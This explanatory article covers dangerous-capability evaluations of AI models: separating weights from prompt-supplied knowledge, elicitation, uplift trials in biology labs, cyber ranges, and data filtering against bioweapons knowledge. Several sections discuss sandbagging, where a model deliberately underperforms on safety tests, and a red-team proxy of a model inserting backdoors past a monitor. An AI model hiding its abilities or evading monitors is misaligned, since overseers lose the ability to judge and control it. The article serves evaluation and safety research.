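# Separating what an AI model can do from what its prompt supplies in dangerous-capability evaluations

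## What a dangerous-capability evaluation measures

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether an AI model can do, or help someone do, something that could cause severe harm. Most of these tests concern biology, chemistry or cyberattacks. Most of the models tested are large language models, which take in text and produce text, code or commands to other software. The companies that build the models do much of the testing in-house, as Business Standard's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* reported in November 2026. Government bodies, including the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), also run tests.

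AISI's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* describes several kinds of test. The kind that requires the fewest resources is a set of questions whose answers a second model grades against an expert's marking scheme. In agent tasks, the model works by itself over many steps, for example to find a "flag" hidden in a target computer system. Domain experts may also probe a model by hand. Uplift studies, which are slow and hard to design, compare how well people do a task with the model and with existing tools such as internet search.

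Different forms of evaluation can give different results, so a high score on written answers does not show that a model helps people do laboratory work. CSIS's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, an introduction from a Washington think tank, cites a study in which non-experts with a frontier model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible biology protocol compared with people who had only the internet. It also cites a trial with 153 participants in a real laboratory, where mid-2025 models had no significant effect on completing multistage work.

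### From a score to a decision

A capability threshold usually links a score to a decision. AISI uses the term for a specific, testable ability that indicates potentially severe risk and should trigger some action once a model has it. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) gives two ways a model can reach the Critical level in cybersecurity under the Preparedness Framework, the company's rulebook for such risks. The model may, without human intervention, identify and develop functional "zero-day" exploits (working attacks on previously unknown flaws) of all severity levels in many hardened real-world critical systems. Or it may devise and carry out novel attack strategies from start to finish against hardened targets, "given only a high level desired goal", which limits what the prompt may contribute.

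In August 2026 OpenAI concluded from internal tests and expert assessments that it could not rule out this level for GPT-6 Astra, then unreleased. The company tightened the isolation of its test environments, monitored every use of the model as an agent, and paused internal work that did not yet meet the new controls. By the time the model came out in September, OpenAI had rated it Critical and limited its strongest cyber functions to a small group of trusted testers, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). GPT-6.2 Astra received the same rating in November. Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026) reported that OpenAI tightened its default restrictions on risky requests and acknowledged that this would hinder legitimate security research.

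Assigning a rating takes judgment. OpenAI gave GPT-6.2 Astra its rating although, by Infobae's account, no model broke into a fully protected target and the 15 hardest challenges stayed unsolved. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 explains the company's CB-2 threshold as the ability to functionally replace the rare experts whose scarcity limits the development of novel chemical or biological weapons. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, the blogger thezvi agreed that the company's newer model falls short of CB-2, but asked what higher number would have crossed it. To judge a rating, a reader has to look at the tests behind it and at what the testers put into them.

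### What is in the model and what reaches it from outside

A model's weights are the billions of numbers that training adjusts, and they hold whatever the model retains from training. The prompt is the text the model receives when it is used. The context window is the limit on how much text it can work with at once. In-context information is task-relevant material that reaches the model through its input, such as a document, a hint, a worked example or a search result.

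Tools are programs that the model can call, such as a command line or a web browser. A scaffold is software around the model that gives it tools, memory, repeated attempts or a plan. Tools and scaffolds don't change the model's weights, but fine-tuning does, because it is further training on a smaller and more specific set of examples.

Developers train commercial models to refuse certain requests and often add separate filters, so the public rarely sees everything a model can do. Anthropic released Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 as two configurations of one model. Fable is for general use and has additional safeguards in areas such as biology and cybersecurity, while Mythos is for vetted users and has more permissive safeguards. Two products can therefore behave quite differently even when they share the same underlying model.

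### One question, three results

Suppose an evaluator wants to know whether a model can set up antique looms. She starts with one question, which asks how many turns of the tension wheel an imaginary loom, the 1911 Halvorsen, needs for linen. The correct answer is seven. Given only the question, the model fails. When she pastes the right page of the loom's manual into the prompt, the model answers seven. She then fine-tunes a fresh copy of the model for an hour on questions and answers about old looms, and it answers seven without the manual.

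The failure shows only that this model, given this prompt, did not produce an answer that the grader accepted on this attempt. The weights may still contain the number. The model may have guessed when it could have worked out the answer, or given a correct answer in a format that the grader rejected. In terms used in memory research, the failure may be one of encoding (the weights never stored the fact) or recall (the weights stored it, but the model did not produce it).

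The success with the manual shows that the model can find a number on a page and use it. The model could do the same for a loom invented after its training, so the result does not show whether the number was already in the weights.

The model's success after fine-tuning shows that an hour of that training is enough for it to get the answer without the manual. Whether it already had the ability depends a good deal on the training examples. If they included the Halvorsen's linen setting, the training may have taught it. If they all concerned other looms, the case for an existing ability is stronger, though the model could still have learned from them that linen generally takes seven turns.

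### Removing an obstacle and supplying content

The evaluator can also change the prompt to overcome a refusal, without supplying content as she did with the manual page. Suppose the model had first replied that it could not advise on machinery that might injure someone. The evaluator explains that she is a museum conservator and asks for a single number, and the model answers seven. Her new wording contains no information about tension wheels, so unless the model made a lucky guess, the answer came from its weights.

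A rough way to check whether added text supplies knowledge is to give it to a person who knows nothing about looms and see whether they can then answer the question. The check is rough because many additions both help the model use what it already knows and give it new information. A worked example, for instance, shows the expected format and often a method as well. Telling the model to break the task into steps adds no content, but a list of the correct steps may be half the answer.

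Refusal is the most obvious obstacle to measuring what a model can do. Evaluators can get past it with a helpful-only model, which the developer has trained to comply with requests it would otherwise refuse. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports using such a variant to measure how well the model could plan and run a simulated covert influence operation. Wrong format and low effort are more ordinary obstacles, and probably easier to overlook. A stranger obstacle is sandbagging, in which a model conceals its true capability.

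In this field, "elicitation" means any procedure meant to bring a model's test performance closer to the best it can do, so the word covers both removing obstacles and supplying content. AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* says the aim is to "unlock or enhance" latent abilities. Its list of techniques runs from prompts that encourage strategic thinking, which need not add any facts, to internet access, which can add any fact on the web. AISI's *Early lessons* counts documents as part of prompt engineering. Developers also group the two kinds of help together. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes a company framework that lists prompting, fine-tuning and tool use together as ways to improve performance, overcome refusals and avoid underestimating the model. The review gave that company half marks for its justification, but for a separate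 reason, which was that the company had not tied its elicitation to the efforts a real attacker might make.

There is a good reason to define capability broadly. Someone who intends harm will use whatever works, so an evaluator who wants to know what that person could achieve has no reason to leave documents out of the prompt. But a reader may mistake the resulting score for a measure of the weights alone, or make the opposite error and treat a score from a bare prompt as a measure of what is possible.

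The second of those mistakes comes from under-elicitation, in which the evaluator leaves an obstacle in place and mistakes the resulting low score for inability. The effect can be large. AISI's protocol cites research in which elicitation improved performance as much as a five- to twentyfold increase in the computation used for training. *Frontier Lag* (2026) cites work by METR, an organisation that evaluates models, in which differences in elicitation on certain agent tasks mattered far more than differences between model versions. Neither result separates the effect of removing obstacles from the effect of supplying content, so neither shows how much of the gain came from capabilities already in the weights.

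Filters outside the model cause the same error. *FUSE* (2026), a framework for these evaluations that its developers tested on twelve models, found that the companies hosting the models silently filtered at rates from zero to 78.6 per cent, which made it hard to separate the behaviour of the service from that of the weights. A developer can raise a service's safety score by tuning such a filter without making the model less capable.

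*The Safety Gap Toolkit* (2025), which tests models whose weights are public, deals with refusal by measuring it separately. Its estimate of effective dangerous capability is a product:

effective capability = rate of compliance with harmful requests × accuracy on a proxy test of dangerous knowledge

The safety gap is the difference in effective capability between the model as released and the same model with its safeguards removed. In an invented example, the released model complies with 10 per cent of requests and scores 80 per cent on the proxy test, so its effective capability is the product, 0.08. Without safeguards it complies with 95 per cent of requests and its accuracy is unchanged, which gives 0.76. The gap of 0.68 therefore comes entirely from the safeguards' effect on compliance. The estimate is limited because it combines compliance on one set of questions with accuracy on another.

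The other error is crediting the model with what the prompt supplied, and the cyber benchmark ExploitBench makes this easy to do. CAISI describes the benchmark as a measure of whether a model can develop a complete exploit "given a vulnerability". *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*, by the security vendor Socket, lists what the test provides: known flaws in V8 (the engine that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser), the patches for them, vulnerable and fixed versions of the program, and debugging tools. GPT-6 Astra's score of 100 per cent is good evidence that it can turn a known flaw into an attack, but not that it can find the flaw, and the first route to OpenAI's Critical level requires both. Socket also reports OpenAI's warning that earlier exposure to these historical flaws may have inflated the result.

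### Why a result is only a lower bound

A score is a lower bound on a model's ability. A model that passes a fair test can do the task under the test's conditions, but one that fails may still be able to do it. *What Lies Beyond Perception* (2026) argues that behavioural testing gives no upper bound unless the model cooperates, because a capable model can behave exactly like one that lacks the ability. Even a cooperative model's score would not establish an upper bound, since evaluators try only some of the possible prompts, tools and budgets. AISI wrote in *Early lessons* that it had a long way to go before it could claim to be near the "ceiling" that a well-motivated actor could reach.

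Zero Energy, AISI's newest cyber test, is a simulated company network with no deliberately planted way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on 1 December, reports that both models solved it in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. The models had a computer with network access, but their instructions contained only the objective, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). AISI also ran the test with the internet off, so the models could not look anything up. Far more of this result must come from the weights than in the case of ExploitBench. AISI still treated the result as a minimum, as Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reported, and better scaffolding, a bigger budget or a human steering the model could all improve on it.

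However, the bound applies to the whole setup that AISI tested. A misconfigured router let the models reach protected internal services without first breaking into machines at the network's edge. Mathur, in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, quotes AISI's description of this as an unintended start "from a position of assumed compromise". GPT-6.2 Astra's 12 successes in 12 runs are therefore a lower bound on what it can do from that position, and AISI plans to test starts from outside and inside separately. The result does not bound what the public version of the model can do, because AISI had disabled the cyber safeguards. Similarly, a right answer with the loom manual is a lower bound on what the model can do with the manual. Which bound an evaluator should claim depends on the decision the score will inform.

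A score can be too high even for the arrangement tested. If evaluators adjust their prompts on the tasks they later score, the prompts may fit only those tasks. AISI guards against this by using separate tasks for elicitation and testing.

### Why the source of an ability matters

An attacker doesn't care whether help came from the model's weights or from a document, but the people deciding on release and safeguards need to know, because different people control the weights and the documents.

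Some developers publish their weights for anyone to download. Anyone with enough computing power can then retrain the model, which can remove refusals that earlier training put in. AISI found that open-weight models were four to seven months behind closed ones on cyber tasks and that their safeguards were easy to bypass because nobody controls access, according to The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago*. AISI cautioned that the finding did not predict whether open models would match the more recent jumps. After Zero Energy, it said that comparable cyber abilities may appear in open-weight models in 2027, according to Fakti.bg's *OpenAI model solves Britain's toughest cyber test*. For an open-weight model, an ability that an hour of fine-tuning can add deserves nearly as much attention as one already in the weights.

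If a model succeeds only with a certain document in its prompt, the risk depends on who has that document. Anyone can paste in a public document, so a test that leaves it out may understate what a user could do. A novice would not have a hint that an expert evaluator wrote for the test, so a score obtained with that hint will overstate what a novice could do. CSIS recommends that evaluators ask what risk a model adds to the tools that a given actor already has. A model that only repeats an answer from a public manual adds little risk.

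A hosted model runs on its developer's computers, where the developer can withdraw tools, filter requests and monitor accounts. OpenAI applies a stricter boundary to accounts it judges higher-risk, and reports that Astra refuses 91.5 per cent of requests in its cyber jailbreak tests (attempts to talk a model past its refusals), against 59 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. With safeguards off, Astra is also far more capable of cyberattacks than Sol, so treating a higher refusal rate as a sign of lower ability would rank the two models in the wrong order. Tool restrictions cover only the tools the developer provides, and a customer with programming access can usually connect the model to their own web search or command line.

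## Deciding what the score has to bound

A claim that a model can do X is incomplete unless it specifies with what help, for whom and at what cost. In a harmless example from biotechnology, OpenAI and Ginkgo Bioworks reported that GPT-5, connected to Ginkgo's robotic laboratory, had helped to make a common test protein for $422 a gram, against an earlier record of $698. According to Buntz (2026), in *A team of scientists and GPT-5 beat a protein cost benchmark*, people chose the goal and set the limits of the experiments, and GPT-5 designed the details. The biggest improvement came when the team gave GPT-5 the internet, a computer and data analysis tools, but the scientists switched to better biological materials at the same step. The 40 per cent saving therefore came from the people, robots, documents and model together, and the result doesn't show what GPT-5 would have achieved without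 the rest.

### From a score to an upper bound

*When does capability elicitation bound risk?*, a post from the AI safety research group Redwood Research, defines a capability evaluation as something that should produce a numerical upper bound on how high particular models will score on some measure of risk in a particular deployment. A test score alone is only a lower bound. The upper bound comes from an argument that nobody and nothing in the real deployment will do better than the testers did.

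The post divides the work into four steps. The evaluator first chooses a risk metric, such as the number of backdoors (hidden ways in) that a model inserts into a company's code each month. She then constructs a proxy task that resembles the dangerous task or contains easier parts of it, such as a set of programming problems in which the model tries to insert backdoors while a monitor watches. In the elicitation step, a red team (people playing the attacker) prompts the model to carry out the most promising attacks. Finally, she extrapolates from the proxy results to a cautious estimate for the real deployment. Strong elicitation cannot make up for a poor proxy, such as a written test that stands in for laboratory work.

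Redwood Research separates two purposes of elicitation. Human-bounding elicitation sets an upper bound on what a human adversary could get from the model, for instance by building a scaffold around it or fine-tuning it. Generalisation-bounding elicitation sets an upper bound on what the model might do because inputs in deployment "unlock" dangerous behaviour. For either purpose, the developer uses a "bounding adversary" at least as dangerous as the person or model it stands in for.

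With a human adversary, the argument rests on comparing the red team's labour and skill with the attackers'. The post's example is a red team of 100 full-time contractors, who probably outnumber the likely pool of lone-wolf terrorists and are probably more skilled. Giving the red team documents that an attacker could get is legitimate, because without them it would be weaker than an attacker who has them. If the red team fails even with documents the attacker could not get, such as an expert's private notes, the attacker will probably fail too. If it succeeds with those documents, that is only weak evidence that the attacker would succeed without them.

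The comparison also goes out of date as other people publish better scaffolds and training methods, and no red team can match the entire machine-learning research community. The post proposes treating a changing deployment as a series of fixed ones and repeating the evaluation as methods improve. This works while the weights stay secure on the developer's servers, because the developer can still respond to a worse result. A developer who has already published the weights can't withdraw the model after a later evaluation.

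### When the model may be holding back

Documents are much less help in bounding what the model might do of its own accord, because the concern is that it has an ability and doesn't use it during the test. If the evaluator adds a manual and the model still fails, it could be holding back. If it succeeds, she has learned only that it can use the manual. She needs evidence about why the model fails without one.

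Redwood Research lists several reasons a model might perform below its ability. It may be sandbagging, it may still be averse to harmful tasks after helpful-only training, or it may imitate what a person would write when it could do better by another method. Redwood argues that helpful-only training will remove most such behaviour if it also appears during that training. Aversion to harm probably will appear if the developer includes some dangerous tasks, but sandbagging confined to a few strategically important tests might not.

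The developer then has to argue separately that such targeted sandbagging is unlikely. Relevant evidence includes whether the model can work out a sandbagging strategy, whether its scores break sharply with the trend from earlier models, and whether it fails easy questions while answering hard ones. Sandbagging is easier to notice if it affects only a few tasks, and more likely to be trained out of the model if it affects many. The post judged the models of its time to be barely on the edge of this kind of deceptive reasoning, but evaluators have to reassess this for every new model.

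If the developer can't rule out sandbagging, she can fine-tune the model on some dangerous tasks and test it on others. This only works if a model that would hold back on the test tasks would also hold back on the training tasks, and if training would then remove the behaviour. Randomly splitting ten tasks into two halves doesn't guarantee the first condition. If the model holds back only on collusion with other AI systems, and that task lands in the test half, there is no sandbagging during training for the fine-tuning to remove.

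### What it is to have an ability

All of this assumes that a model can have an ability without showing it. *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?* (Harding and Sharadin, 2024) gives a philosophical account of what that means. In the account's crude form, a model has a capability to do X "just when it would reliably succeed at doing X if it 'tried'". A model "tries" to do X when the best explanation of its output is that the output is directed at doing X, which doesn't imply that the model has a mind.

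The precise version adds background conditions, which include the wording of the prompt, how the software picks each word from the model's probabilities, and any scaffold. A model is able to do X if, under some set of these conditions, it reliably succeeds on the questions where it tries. A correct answer isn't always evidence of ability, because the model may produce it by accident while trying to do something else.

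Harding and Sharadin offer a behavioural test of whether a model is trying to do a task. Its output should change when the evaluator changes the input in a way that matters to the task, and stay the same when she makes an irrelevant change. Suppose a prompt says "Whatever I ask, output 57" and then asks for the sum of 23 and 34. The model answers 57, which is correct. If the evaluator changes 23 to 24, a model that is adding will answer 58, and one that is following the instruction will still answer 57.

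The loom from the previous section is a harder case, because the model gave the right setting only with the manual page in its prompt. It would still pass a casual version of the test, since it can find the figure for wool on the page and give the same answer when the question is rephrased. To separate knowledge of the loom from reading, the evaluator has to change something that affects only one of them, so she changes the seven on the page to a nine. The real loom still needs seven turns, so if the model now answers nine, reading explains its output better than stored knowledge does.

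On this account, the model's success isn't evidence that it knows the Halvorsen. Harding and Sharadin rule out a similar case, in which a model succeeds by repeating information from the prompt. But the altered page doesn't show that the knowledge is missing, since a model might have the right number in its weights and still use the one on the page. To find out whether the model has the knowledge, the evaluator also needs a closed-book test.

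The verdict changes if the claim is about a particular environment. Harding and Sharadin describe a man who can't detect forged Ming vases in general but has memorised every vase his auction house will show him. He can detect forgeries there. Likewise, if every workshop keeps the manual beside the loom, we can fairly say that the model can supply loom settings in those workshops.

The account has two weak points that affect dangerous-capability evaluations. Under its protocol, the evaluator discards outputs that were not attempts, so a refusal doesn't count as a failure. But a model that always answered one turn too few would pass the behavioural test. Its answers would vary with the cloth and stay the same when she rephrased the question, so she would record an honest attempt and a wrong answer. Harding and Sharadin accept that behaviour alone can't always settle what an output is directed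 at, and that evaluators may need to examine the model's internal workings.

The other weakness is an old objection to this way of analysing abilities. If safety training were so effective that no prompt could get the model to attempt a harmful task, it might still be true that the model would succeed if it tried, yet most people would say that it had lost the ability. For a model with public weights, the analysis arguably gives the more useful answer, because someone could retrain the model to try.

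### What the same person could do without the model

Harding and Sharadin also distinguish what a model can do from what a person can do by using it. An inexperienced programmer might be able to write malware with the help of a model that could not write it alone. They leave the connection between the two abilities for other work, but a decision about misuse usually depends on what a person can do with the model.

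The quantity to measure is therefore uplift, the model's addition to what the same person could do with ordinary tools. Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, propose three conditions for measuring it: people working with their usual tools, the model working alone, and people working with the model. They express uplift as a ratio:

U = performance of people with the model ÷ performance of people without it

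A ratio of 1 means that the model made no difference, and 5 means that it multiplied performance by five. Readers also need the two underlying rates, because a rise from 0.1 to 0.5 per cent and a rise from 10 to 50 per cent both give a ratio of 5. If nobody succeeds without the model, the ratio becomes infinite, which Vaccaro and colleagues treat as a flag for a new capability. In a small study, a single lucky success with the model could produce that result.

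Testing the model alone shows whether people are getting everything they could from it. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, 2026) compared novices with and without language models on eight sets of computer-based biology tasks, some of which allowed up to 13 hours. Novices with models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95 per cent confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87), but the models alone often scored higher than the novices using them. On one virology test, novices with models scored 28 per cent and the latest models alone scored 55 to 61 per cent, according to *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* (Hindustan Times). An assisted novice's score is therefore a poor upper bound on what a more practised user could achieve with the model.

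### A trial with novices in the laboratory

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, 2026) made the comparison using physical work in the 153-person trial that CSIS cites. They recruited people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, and randomly assigned 77 to use language models and the internet and 76 to use the internet alone. Everyone received four hours of training in using language models before working in 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025.

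The five tasks together represented the stages of making a virus from a known genetic sequence, but used harmless materials. Participants received the goals but no protocols, and had to pick the right materials from an inventory that included irrelevant ones. Staff gave no technical guidance, and the people who assessed the samples didn't know which group had produced them. The models came from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and ran without the usual filters on dangerous requests.

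Hong and colleagues preregistered completion of three core tasks as their main outcome: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four people with language models (5.2 per cent) and five with only the internet (6.6 per cent) completed all three. The risk ratio, which is the uplift ratio applied to success rates, was 0.79 (95 per cent confidence interval 0.24 to 2.62). The data were thus compatible with the models cutting the success rate to about a quarter of the internet-only rate or raising it to more than two and a half times that rate.

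The interval is so wide because very few people finished. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 18.8 per cent without models and 40.4 per cent with them. At the rates they observed, the trial had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. Vaccaro and colleagues warn against reading "no significant difference" in a trial like this as evidence of safety. They recommend an equivalence test, in which researchers decide beforehand which effects would be too small to matter and then check whether the data exclude anything larger. The confidence interval from Hong and colleagues' trial excludes the fivefold uplift that Vaccaro and colleagues use as an example of a worrying effect, but it doesn't exclude a twofold one.

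Other results in the trial lean towards a modest benefit. In the cell-growing task, 68.8 per cent of the group with models succeeded, against 55.3 per cent of the others, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. A larger share of that group also reached 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked. Pooling all five tasks in a statistical model, the researchers estimated a 1.4-fold increase in success on a typical task, with a 95 per cent range from 0.74 to 2.62. But they chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than the registered outcome.

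The trial does not bound the worst case, as Hong and colleagues say. Participants did the tasks as separate exercises and didn't have to obtain materials or set up a laboratory. They used ordinary chat products without specialised scaffolds, and forty per cent of those with models never uploaded an image. In the terms of the Redwood post, these volunteers could represent lone novices with a chatbot, but not a trained biologist or someone with purpose-built software.

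The age of the models also limits the result. One explanation for the gap between written tests and laboratory work is tacit knowledge, the hands-on skill that text conveys badly. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, reviewed the participants' conversations with the models and found that the models had often given incorrect advice, so tacit knowledge was probably not the only barrier. Their analysis, for the biosecurity group SecureBio and the research organisation RAND, also shows that the models of 2026 gave more accurate advice than those of mid-2025. Better advice could raise the success rate even if novices had no more hands-on skill, so the 5.2 per cent is weak evidence about current models.

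### Writing the claim

An evaluator can avoid most of these ambiguities by writing the claim before running the test and leaving only the results blank. Six entries are usually enough.

1. Name the actor and their level of skill. State whether the claim concerns a person using the model or the model acting alone. If the worry is that the model may act unprompted, plan for evidence about holding back as well.
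2. List the information the actor already has or could easily find. Give it to the comparison group as well, and record anything further that the testers supply as part of the help.
3. List the tools, including internet access and any scaffold, and say which safeguards were on.
4. Fix the number of attempts, the time allowed and the rate of success that counts. If one attempt succeeds 5 per cent of the time and attempts are independent, ten attempts give about a 40 per cent chance of at least one success. For some harms, one may be enough.
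5. Set the training budget. It may be zero for a hosted model that users cannot fine-tune, but a claim about public weights has to allow for an attacker who trains the model for the worst case.
6. Give the date of the test and the events that would end the claim's validity, such as a new version of the model, a better scaffold or the publication of the weights.

Here is an invented claim about the loom. In November 2026, museum volunteers with no weaving experience, who had the manual and a web browser, set up the Halvorsen correctly in 14 of 20 sessions with the model and 11 of 20 without it. Each session lasted two hours and allowed unlimited questions. The model had no tools, its normal safeguards were on, and nobody had trained it further. The claim expires when the developer updates the model or connects it to the web. It is an estimate for those volunteers. To use it as an upper bound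 for a wider public, the evaluator would have to account for chance in such a small sample and argue that the volunteers were at least as capable as the people she is worried about.

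## Separating what the model knows from what the prompt tells it

After listing the information that the testers will supply, an evaluator can measure how much of the score depends on it. She asks the model the same questions closed-book, with no other text, and open-book, with a text that contains the answer. As a control, she also asks them with an irrelevant text of the same length.

She needs the control because a long input can lower a model's performance by itself. *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval* (2025) tested five models on mathematics, question answering and coding. Performance fell by between 13.9 and 85 per cent as the inputs grew, even when the models could find everything relevant. A passage might therefore supply a useful fact and still leave the score unchanged, because the extra length lowers performance as much as the fact raises it.

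The kind of irrelevant text also matters. In *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not* (2026), a small model scored 59.1 per cent on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of general knowledge. Its score fell to 57.5 per cent with neutral filler at 4,096 tokens (words or pieces of words), and to 36.0 per cent with blank space at the same length. The control should therefore be ordinary prose. For the loom question, a page from a typewriter manual would do. A page from the loom's own manual with the linen setting blacked out is a stricter control, because it shows whether the rest of the page gives the answer away.

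The wording, the order of the options and the number of attempts should stay the same in all three runs, so that the evaluator can compare the runs question by question. Suppose a model gets 60 of 100 questions right closed-book and 90 open-book. The passages may have corrected 30 wrong answers and left the right ones unchanged, or corrected 36 and turned six right answers wrong. The total is the same either way, but in the second case those six answers would be worth reading, because the passages supplied for them may be misleading or wrong.

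### Reading the results

High scores both with and without the document suggest that the model doesn't need it. Either the model learned the answers in training or the questions reveal them, and withholding the document would change little.

A low closed-book score and a high open-book score show that the model can use the text it is given, but they don't show whether its weights also contain the facts.

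If both scores are low, the evaluator should check the answer key and try harmless passages of similar length and difficulty. If the model can answer questions about the harmless passages, it may be refusing the dangerous subject, or a safeguard may be interfering. If it fails on those too, it probably can't handle texts of that kind.

Sometimes the score falls when the evaluator adds the relevant text. If the irrelevant text lowers it just as much, length is the likely cause. If only the relevant text lowers it, the cause is that text's content, perhaps because it contradicts what the model learned in training or triggers a refusal. If the text chosen as irrelevant raises the score, it probably contains something relevant to the task.

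With long documents, an open-book failure can also mean the model never found the right passage. *FDARxBench* (2026), a harmless benchmark on US drug labels, tests models with no label, the whole label, passages that a search program picks out, and exactly the right passage. A model that succeeds only with the right passage has trouble finding evidence, while one that fails even then has trouble reasoning from it.

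Closed-book runs are also useful in tests of reading, where prior knowledge can contaminate the results. *RECON* (2026) tested three models on 1,604 questions about long case files without giving them the files. It then removed the 190 questions (11.8 per cent) that at least two of the models answered correctly.

### Training one model with the biology and another without it

Usually nobody knows exactly what a model's weights hold, so an evaluator can't check what a low closed-book score means. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) avoided this problem by controlling the training text. They trained language models from scratch, some on ordinary text and others on text with material related to biological threats filtered out. All the models had the same architecture, 6.9 billion parameters (individual weights) and 550 billion tokens of training.

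Both filters used a list of 6,178 technical terms that a language model had extracted from scientific papers. In the main phase of training, both removed every document that contained at least two of the terms, which was about 8 per cent of documents. In a shorter final phase, the strong filter applied the same rule and removed about 9 per cent. The weak filter passed flagged documents to a second model that let some back in, so it removed only about 5 per cent. Filtering had little effect on general knowledge, as measured by MMLU, on which the unfiltered model scored 44.9 per cent, the strongly filtered one 43.2 and the weakly filtered one 44.8.

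Filtering doesn't guarantee that the knowledge is absent. The list of terms missed about 2 per cent of the relevant papers in a labelled sample. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) also describes early work in which a language model had learned some basic French, although its training data seemed to contain none.

O'Brien and colleagues tested their models on WMDP-Bio, a public set of four-option questions about fairly harmless facts that stand in for dangerous ones. They had to deal with a flaw in the test before they could say what the filter had removed.

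### When the question gives the answer away

Always picking the longest answer on WMDP-Bio gives a score of 46 per cent, according to O'Brien and colleagues, compared with 25 per cent for random guessing. Question writers probably make the correct answer longer by adding qualifications to make it precise. Three language models scored between 50 and 55 per cent when they saw the four options but not the question.

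The team used two remedies. In one, they removed the 405 questions that all three of those models had guessed from the options alone, which left 868. In the other, they showed the model each question without any options and calculated the probability it gave each of the four answers as a continuation, adjusted for length. The most probable answer counted as the model's choice. The model never sees the options together, so it can't compare them. For this method, the team dropped questions that make no sense without a list, such as those with "both A and C" as an option, which left 1,076.

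| Accuracy on WMDP-Bio (random guessing gives 25%) | Unfiltered | Strong filter | Weak filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| All questions | 52.8% | 39.9% | 41.2% |
| 405 questions guessable from the options | 73.3% | 49.1% | 56.8% |
| The other 868 questions | 43.2% | 34.7% | 33.9% |
| Each answer scored separately (1,076 questions) | 36.3% | 24.4% | 26.8% |

The strongly filtered model did no better than chance when the team scored each answer separately, though it had seemed to retain a fair amount of knowledge on the full test. Other models also do worse when their answers are scored separately. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, a Meta model of similar size, fell from 72.4 per cent on the full test to 46.3 per cent.

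Removing guessable questions probably also removes some that measure knowledge. If anyone could guess the answers to those 405 questions, filtering the training text should have made little difference to the score on them. But the strong filter cut that score by 24 points, against less than 9 on the questions that remained. One explanation is that a model that knows biology can often see that three of the four options are false. Another is that exposure to biology makes a model better at exploiting clues in biology questions. O'Brien and colleagues suspected something similar when further training on deliberately false biology documents often raised scores. An evaluator can avoid choosing between these explanations by reporting results on the removed questions separately, as they did.

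Scoring answers separately favors likely wording as well as truth, so a model could know a fact and still assign a higher probability to a false answer with more familiar phrasing. It also requires access to the model's probabilities, which companies that host models don't always provide.

The filtered models might also have done badly because the filter had removed examples of multiple-choice questions along with the biology. To check, the team trained the unfiltered and weakly filtered models on almost 99,000 multiple-choice documents from other subjects. Both improved by about two points on the 868 questions, and the gap between them stayed at about ten points. Unfamiliarity with the format therefore explains very little of the gap.

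### Restoring the knowledge by training

A model with a low closed-book score could still have knowledge that a little training would bring out. O'Brien and colleagues therefore fine-tuned the models on 24,453 papers related to biological threats, for up to 10,000 steps (weight updates) and about 300 million tokens. They did this four times, twice adjusting all the weights and twice adjusting a small added set. The papers included some of the sources for WMDP-Bio's questions, so the training was close to ideal preparation for the test.

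The filtered models still showed substantial resistance, whereas earlier safeguards, which developers add after the main training, had consistently failed within several hundred training steps. The team also trained the models on ordinary Wikipedia text. This didn't improve the filtered models' scores, but it quickly undid circuit-breaking, a safeguard the team tested for comparison. Circuit-breaking trains a model to scramble its internal activity on text about a chosen subject while processing other text normally. If unrelated training can bring the answers back, the knowledge was probably still in the weights.

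O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that ten thousand steps is not many in absolute terms. The training took about 17 hours on two high-end processors, and anyone able to run it could run it for longer. The researchers think good training text may be harder to obtain than computing power, and point out that WMDP's developers spent more than $200,000 on its datasets and questions. It is unknown how far an attacker could get with a cheaper collection.

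These results are interpretable because they include an unfiltered model for comparison. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) illustrates the need for one with Evo 2, a biological model whose developers excluded some viral genomes from its training data. Other researchers improved some of its dual-use abilities by fine-tuning it on those genomes, but nobody knows how well it would have performed if it had been trained on them from the start. The study therefore uses its own protein models, trained with different levels of filtering, and measures how much computing it takes to recover the lost ability.

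### Supplying the knowledge in the prompt

For the open-book test, O'Brien and colleagues took 1,000 abstracts from the same collection of papers and had another model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, write a multiple-choice question about each. Every question had to make sense without the abstract and have a single correct answer that an expert would know. The team also told Claude to avoid making the correct answer the longest, and chose in advance which letter would be correct. They then gave the questions to their models with and without the abstracts.

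With the abstract in the prompt, both the filtered models and the unfiltered one performed well. Filtering had kept facts out of the weights, but the models could still use those facts when the prompt supplied them. By contrast, models with circuit-breaking, whether filtered or not, often failed even when the prompt contained the answer.

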